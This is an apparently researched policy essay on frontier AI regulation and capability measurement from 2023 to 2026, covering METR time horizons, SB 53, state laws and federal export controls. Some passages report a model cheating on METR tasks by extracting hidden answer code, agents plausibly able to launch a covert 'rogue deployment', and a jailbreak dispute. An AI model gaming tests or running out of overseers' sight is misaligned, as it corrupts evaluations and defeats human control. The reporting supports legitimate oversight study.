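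The error bars are wide mainly because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take a person 16 hours or more, so a few successes or failures can move the estimate for a strong model by many hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The three-year trend is much more reliable than the ranking of any two recent models.

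Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure in June 2026. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

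In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some tasks that a computer can check. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

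### Do time horizons describe real work?

The main criticism of the time horizon is that METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, while an employee has to deal with vague requests, old code and colleagues who disagree. METR acknowledges much the same limitation in its own tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI work inside their companies. He compared the data with an extrapolation of METR's chart, in which the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. That task length was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

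Part of this gap comes from using an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement. The highest 80 percent figure in METR's data file was 3.1 hours, for Mythos Preview, which is still about fifteen times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The models OpenAI was using by then should have been at least as good as Mythos Preview. Some internal requests may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Evidence from another workplace supports Naam. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

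Naam's argument seems right about office work but less applicable to the dangers these laws target. An employer handing over a project needs reliability far above 50 percent. An exploit either works or fails, much like METR's tasks, and an attacker who can make a thousand attempts and discard the failures does not need that reliability.

### Has loss of control arrived?

Developers' ratings for autonomy have changed much less than those for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy in January 2025. In July 2026, it found that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High for AI self-improvement, the category that now covers models speeding up their own development.

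Anthropic is closer to declaring that it has met a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company wrote in its November 2026 filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. The threshold requires overall capabilities to be advancing at twice their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed it.

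That investigation found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered this progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that puts dates on loss of control. Naam considered the same scenario far too fast. They were looking at different things. A laboratory can improve its benchmark scores quickly while its models still handle messy assignments badly.

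Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, could fully automate AI research.

A model escaping control is a separate matter from faster research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. This is a judgment about what could happen, based on METR's access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the clearest candidate for the date of an actual incident, though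 not one with the mass casualties or vast damage that SB 53 is meant to prevent.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom's veto, Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation*. In it, the company urged governments to act within eighteen months, arguing that the chance to prevent the risks in advance was closing. As evidence of how fast models were improving, it cited a test of real software repairs, on which the share of problems they solved had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year.

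Eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026. The essay did not say exactly what would happen then, which makes the claim harder to test, but the dates of the three dangers give a reasonable idea:

| Event | Time after the essay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 for biology | Under 7 months |
| OpenAI treats a model as High for biology | 8½ months |
| Anthropic detects the espionage campaign | About 10½ months |
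| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 17 months |
| OpenAI declares a model Critical for cybersecurity | 22 months |
| A developer declares its top threshold for autonomous AI research met | Had not happened after 24 months |

The eighteen-month estimate was very good for cyberattacks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about three weeks before the period ended, and a government that waited until then to start writing rules would have had none in place. The estimate may even have been slightly too long, since foreign spies were successfully using a less capable model in the first year. Eighteen months was too long for biology if a government wanted its rules to apply before companies lost confidence in their own tests, but nobody can yet say whether it was too long for the danger itself. The deadline looks early for loss of control, though perhaps not by much.

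Anthropic was not a neutral forecaster, because it built Mythos Preview, decided when to announce it and wrote the thresholds that it later applied to its own models. But OpenAI's ratings, the British institute's tests and a spy agency's decision to use Claude broadly support its timetable, and Anthropic controlled none of them.

### The best public models on the main legal dates

The table shows what leading public models could do on six legal dates. Companies often have stronger unreleased models. In early 2026, for example, METR put the public frontier at about 12 hours and thought internal models had probably reached 16 or more.

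The time horizons up to August 2025 come from METR's original task set, and the later ones come from its larger set. METR has also revised some scores, raising o3's from 92 minutes to about 110 in the paper's current version, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Legal date | Leading public model | Biology | Cyberattacks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | GPT-4 | Models could fill in some difficult steps, unreliably | No developer rating | About 5 minutes |
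| 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | o1-preview | Could help experts plan known threats; rated Medium | Rated Low | About 22 minutes |
| 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order | o1 | Rated Medium | Rated Low | About 39 minutes |
| 2 August 2025: EU duties begin | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent | Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out serious help to novices | OpenAI's models below High; a criminal was using Claude for extortion | About 1 hour 50 minutes (Grok 4) |
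| 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Safeguards in place as a precaution | OpenAI's models below High; an earlier Claude model had done most of the work in an espionage campaign | About 5.9 hours (GPT-5.2) |
| 2 August 2026: EU enforcement begins | GPT-5.6 Sol | Treated as High | Treated as High | No robust figure; 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure |

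## September 2025 to 2026: SB 53 and the state laws that followed

SB 53, the first American statute written for frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. That was after the developers' biology declarations and the espionage campaign of 2025, but about five weeks before OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity and three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. California was able to act before these last two events because the law mostly required the largest developers to do what they were already doing. Critics' main complaint is that, for the same reason, the state may learn little from the law that it didn't already know.

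### From the working group to Newsom's signature

The experts whom Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. They called for a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would disclose the risks they had found and how they were addressing them, and report serious incidents. They also recommended protections for employees who raised concerns and independent evaluation of safety practices. They drew a parallel with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. The group endorsed no particular bill, but found that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months since its draft.

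At that point SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 9 July Wiener added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Counting from the bill's proposal on 7 January 2025 therefore overstates how long the legislature spent on the frontier rules. They became law 82 days after Wiener added them and became binding after 176 days.

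The July version was stricter than the final one. A week after Wiener's announcement, the Assembly's privacy committee added a requirement for independent audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Amendments on 5 September removed that requirement and much else, and the rewritten bill had to return to the committee on 11 September. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day, and the Senate accepted the changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

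### Why three months was enough

Developers' first duties under the EU AI Act began about 14 months after it was signed, and writing the code of practice took nearly all of that time. SB 53 didn't need a shared code because each company writes its own.

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and Wiener's office described SB 53 as codifying those commitments. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators in a letter that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. In the same letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, Anthropic gave the best argument for writing a voluntary practice into law, which is that companies under competitive pressure may otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programs as their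 models become more powerful.

The state did not have to create a regulator either. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which only had to set up a way to receive them, and the attorney general already had lawyers who could sue. Developers can meet the transparency report requirement by publishing a system card, the document on testing and safety that most of them already released with each new model.

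### What the law requires

SB 53 has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. These are the main duties in the enacted text:

- A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
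- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.
- A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
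- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, most of which by definition involve actual harm, within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- No frontier developer may silence or punish employees responsible for managing these risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on what the company has done.

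Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, while the EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hid a critical safety incident would break the law but owe no fine under that clause.

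Several of the documents the law requires are not due until 2027. From 1 January of that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both must anonymize and aggregate the information. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by the same date, and so is a plan for CalCompute if the legislature funds it.

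### What the legislature dropped

Wiener had given up SB 1047's most disputed requirements before the negotiations of 2025 began in earnest. They included the shutdown capability, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts. The September amendments then weakened SB 53 itself:

| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
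|---|---|---|---|
| Size test, besides computing power | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; shutdown capability | Disclosure of the company's own safety protocol | Disclosure of the company's own framework, which it must follow |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
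| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeats | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Updates to the law's scope | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The attorney general | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |

The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so those protections don't cover an outside tester who finds something alarming. They limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. According to the Assembly committee, legislators made these changes to address opponents' concerns. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

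Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Their objection to the fine seems weak, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount has to reflect how serious the violation is. Their objection to the revenue test was stronger. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size and cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with influential models. Under SB 53, a start-up with $400 million in revenue could release the most capable model in the world and have to publish little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

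Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 largely because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and SB 53 has the same fault. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

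### The evidence dilemma

The main defense of such a modest law is that it prepares the way for better ones. AI policymakers face what the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called an "evidence dilemma". If they act on thin evidence, they may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in ability may leave them no time to respond. Lofgren and Wiener had argued about this in 2024 without using the term.

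A legislature can try to get out of the dilemma by passing a law designed mainly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interprets SB 53 this way. Frontier companies have much of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write the next law. The approach is appealing because it imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small. Publishing an existing framework takes little work, and nobody has to withdraw a model.

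The report's authors are close to its subject. Singer also helped write the California working group's report, and one of his co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was among the group's leaders and has since joined Anthropic. Even so, they describe SB 53 as only a first step. They want California to strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

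Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection. No official inspects models or routinely checks whether a company's staff follow its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum amount of assessment. The working group had asked for both trust and verification, and the legislature enacted little of the verification.

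By late 2026, a California legislator could read the frameworks and transparency reports published under SB 53, but the developers had written them. The quarterly summaries on internal use were confidential. Incident reports were exempt from public records requests, and legislators could see them only if the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services chose to share them. Developers usually did not have to report a near miss that hurt nobody. Much of the best evidence about that year's models, including the British institute's hacking exercises and METR's time horizons, came from testing that SB 53 did not require.

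Disclosure has some value even without checking, because it gives outsiders a fixed text to compare with a company's conduct and makes a broken promise a legal matter. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, thought such measures could shape frontier AI policy for several years. But a legislature that wants to know whether models are becoming dangerous needs information from someone other than the company selling them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, argued for requiring more independent evaluation for this reason.

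OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to go beyond reporting. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors and might also be necessary. Both seem likely, though SB 53's $500 million revenue test would limit the effect on smaller competitors if the legislature applied it to the new duties.

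### The complaint against OpenAI

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had ignored its own safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, *Fortune*).

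OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with High cyber ability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

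Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

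SB 53 makes an exception for false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's best defense would therefore be that its framework never required the safeguards for this model. If the safety report materially changed the framework's rule rather than just explaining it, OpenAI would also have had to publish a revised framework and justify the change within 30 days.

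The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. That left outsiders with two readings of the same paragraph and no ruling on which was correct. The uncertainty also matters for other companies, because Bauer-Kahan had described letting companies define their own protocols, and then holding them to what they wrote, as "fundamentally the basis of this bill".

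The case shows that SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks rather than precise ones, because it penalizes them for breaking their commitments but sets no minimum for what they must commit to. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law basically asked companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Still, the complaint would have had no legal force two months earlier, because companies that departed from their frameworks before 2026 risked embarrassment but not a lawsuit.

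### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act before California passed SB 53, but Governor Hochul did not sign it until December 2025. The original version differed from SB 53 mainly in its deadlines and fines. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident and fined them up to $10 million for a first breach of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones. Legislators had also wanted audits, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the provision was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. By early April 2026, New York had amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53.

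Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the industry's campaign against it.

| Law | Enactment | Application | What it adds |
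|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Published frameworks and transparency reports, confidential incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025, with later amendments | 1 January 2027 | A state oversight office |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audits, more extensive internal whistleblower procedures |

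Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers will also pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. These fees give Illinois funding for supervision that grows with the workload, which SB 53 does not provide.

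An audit under SB 315 tests whether a company has followed its own framework. This would help with a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because someone outside OpenAI would have to examine what the framework required and what the company did. But the auditor has no state standard to measure the framework against, so an audit would not help if the framework itself was weak.

Worries about a patchwork of state laws now look overstated for frontier developers, though Levi and colleagues described the three laws as part of an emerging one and OpenAI had warned of that outcome in 2024. All three states use the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions and structure of the other two. One developer has already published a single governance framework designed to fit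 all three, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In case Congress acts, each law also lets developers meet some duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three laws and concludes that states were right to begin by requiring disclosure, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The argument is persuasive for the frameworks, which companies can revise as their models improve. It is a weaker reason to delay audits, because an auditor can check a company against its own current framework even as the technology changes.

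Illinois legislators gave companies until 2028 to prepare for audits under SB 315. The first audits will begin almost 21 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and two years after SB 1047 would have required audits in California. California is still considering whether to require independent verification.

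## 2025 and 2026: federal action without a frontier AI statute

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Over the next three months, the Trump administration used an executive order, an export-control letter and an informal request to influence when two companies released their best models, and to whom. In one case it acted within three days of a launch, faster than any legislature could have, but it never published a test that a developer could apply in advance.

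### Before Mythos

After revoking Biden's order, the administration focused on removing obstacles for the industry. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, reported that large technology companies welcomed the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan for promising to cut red tape, and that some AI safety advocates gave it qualified support.

The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order giving the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws that might be preempted or challenged in court, as Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress did not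 override the state laws either. In March 2026 Trump proposed a national legislative framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarizes it under six topics, which include children, creators and free speech but not catastrophic risk. In December 2026 SB 53 was still in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were still due to apply from January.

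CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, continued its voluntary tests. In spring 2026, many other leading developers joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access to their models, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

### The June executive order

Mythos Preview made purely voluntary testing look inadequate, because Anthropic alone had decided who would get access to the model. The administration prepared an executive order in response. In late May it seemed ready to sign and had invited AI executives to the White House, but it abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic announced the model.

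The signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. But the final order cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The 30 days don't run up to public release. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has several steps:

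- A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
- The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model next so that they can fix their own systems.
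- The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The classified benchmark for covered models measures only cyber capabilities, so the framework would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

No developer has to take part. The order expressly does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it cites no statute that could support one. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run a permitting system on that basis. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design would leave gaps if a major developer declined to join or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new funding, even for the clearinghouse it created to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

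Many people thought the order was weak at the time. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had briefly considered licensing and then decided it wanted little regulation. The White House defended this restraint. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, it denied that it was overseeing AI models and said such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

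### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model for the general public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, which tells one named company that it needs an export license for a particular item. Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, even if that person was one of its own employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). (Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export".)

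Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government did not publish the letter.

The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security (HEAL Security, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a copy of the letter that Reuters obtained (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). The immediate cause seems to have been a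 disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the flaw as "perceived", and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says Amazon reported it.

The department authorized release to specific trusted partners before fully lifting the controls. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying a license was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

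### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Anthropic's models were still unavailable to the public at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release, but said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE.

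The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Nobody publicly cited a legal power for the request, and the June order did not supply one. The framework that the order called for was not due until 1 August, so OpenAI was following something like its procedure more than a month before the deadline.

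Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not release it.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 13 October 2026), he noted that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

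Conner had explained his reasoning in an earlier essay for the Center for American Progress. A licensing authority decides what standards a product must meet, who may have it early and when the company may sell it. Conner thinks the administration took control of all three decisions, although no single step created a licensing system. He thinks the export controls on Anthropic made the difference, because every developer then knew what could happen to a company that displeased the government. OpenAI agreed to its limited release two weeks after that letter, so its consent is weak evidence that the system was voluntary.

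People with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, says its author's early June prediction that the order would become an involuntary preapproval system had been confirmed by the end of the month.

"Licensing" seems a fair word for June and July 2026, because Anthropic needed a license and OpenAI had good reason to act as if it did. A developer could in principle have ignored the request that OpenAI accepted, but the Commerce Department could then have sent it the same kind of letter it had sent Anthropic, and almost every commercial model has foreign users. The best evidence against the word is that the order disclaims licensing and there was no known penalty for releasing a model without approval.

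Conner's essay is less persuasive about how bad this was. Much of it is about what a president could do with the power, such as giving one political party early access to a model before an election, and he offers no evidence that this happened. He also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

### What the speed bought, and what it cost

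| Federal action | Trigger | Time | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | 56 days | Presidential direction of agencies; voluntary for companies |
| License requirement for Anthropic, 12 June | Fable 5 released, 9 June | 3 days | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI showed the government its plans | Not public | None cited |
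| Anthropic's controls withdrawn, 30 June | License requirement | 18 days | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Broad launch of GPT-5.6 approved, 8 July | Limited release | 12 days | None cited |

In June 2026 neither California nor the EU could have ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model. SB 53 contains no such power, and the European Commission's power to do so did not begin until August. Whether or not Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave online, only export law could have stopped it that week.

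Still, the three-day figure understates the government's delay. The government had known since April what Anthropic's models could do, and the letter came 66 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Because it also came after the launch, any foreign intelligence service that wanted to try Fable 5 had three days to do so. Reviewing the model before release would have been safer for the public and less disruptive for customers, who lost a product they had just begun to use.

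Export law is also a poor fit for some of the dangers. It restricts access to models, especially by foreigners, so it does little if a model escapes its developer's control during internal testing by American staff, or if an American criminal uses a model against an American hospital.

The lack of published criteria is harder to defend than the speed. Transformer called the action arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. Other developers could learn only that a jailbreak of unknown severity might lead to a license requirement and that unspecified safeguards might end it. Classifying a cyber benchmark can be justified because attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models to do well on it, but neither reason explains why the administration also kept the framework's procedures secret. Tech Policy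 Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argued that any trigger, whether secret or public, should be only a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities and a check for changes made after training.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His claim about the law is open to argument, because the section of the act that Lutnick used also provides for an interagency process to identify the technologies it covers. Challenging the letter in court would have been difficult too, since the act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies.

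Independent review mattered more than usual here because the Defense Department had already been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the letter was about safety. The administration says it was, and in June it cited the risk of foreign misuse. Lutnick later said he withdrew the controls after his department evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The quick withdrawal somewhat supports the administration's account, because an administration that mainly wanted to damage Anthropic could have kept the controls longer.

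Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The James Madison Institute had warned in the spring against creating any regulatory choke point, because later administrations would use it as a political tool. That risk is a reason to draft a statute carefully, but an even better reason not to leave the power in letters and private requests, which the next president can use more harshly or abandon without asking Congress.

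### The September accord

The administration continued to prefer agreements. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord also covers protection against models gaining unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Vice President JD Vance presented it as evidence that working with AI companies was better than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

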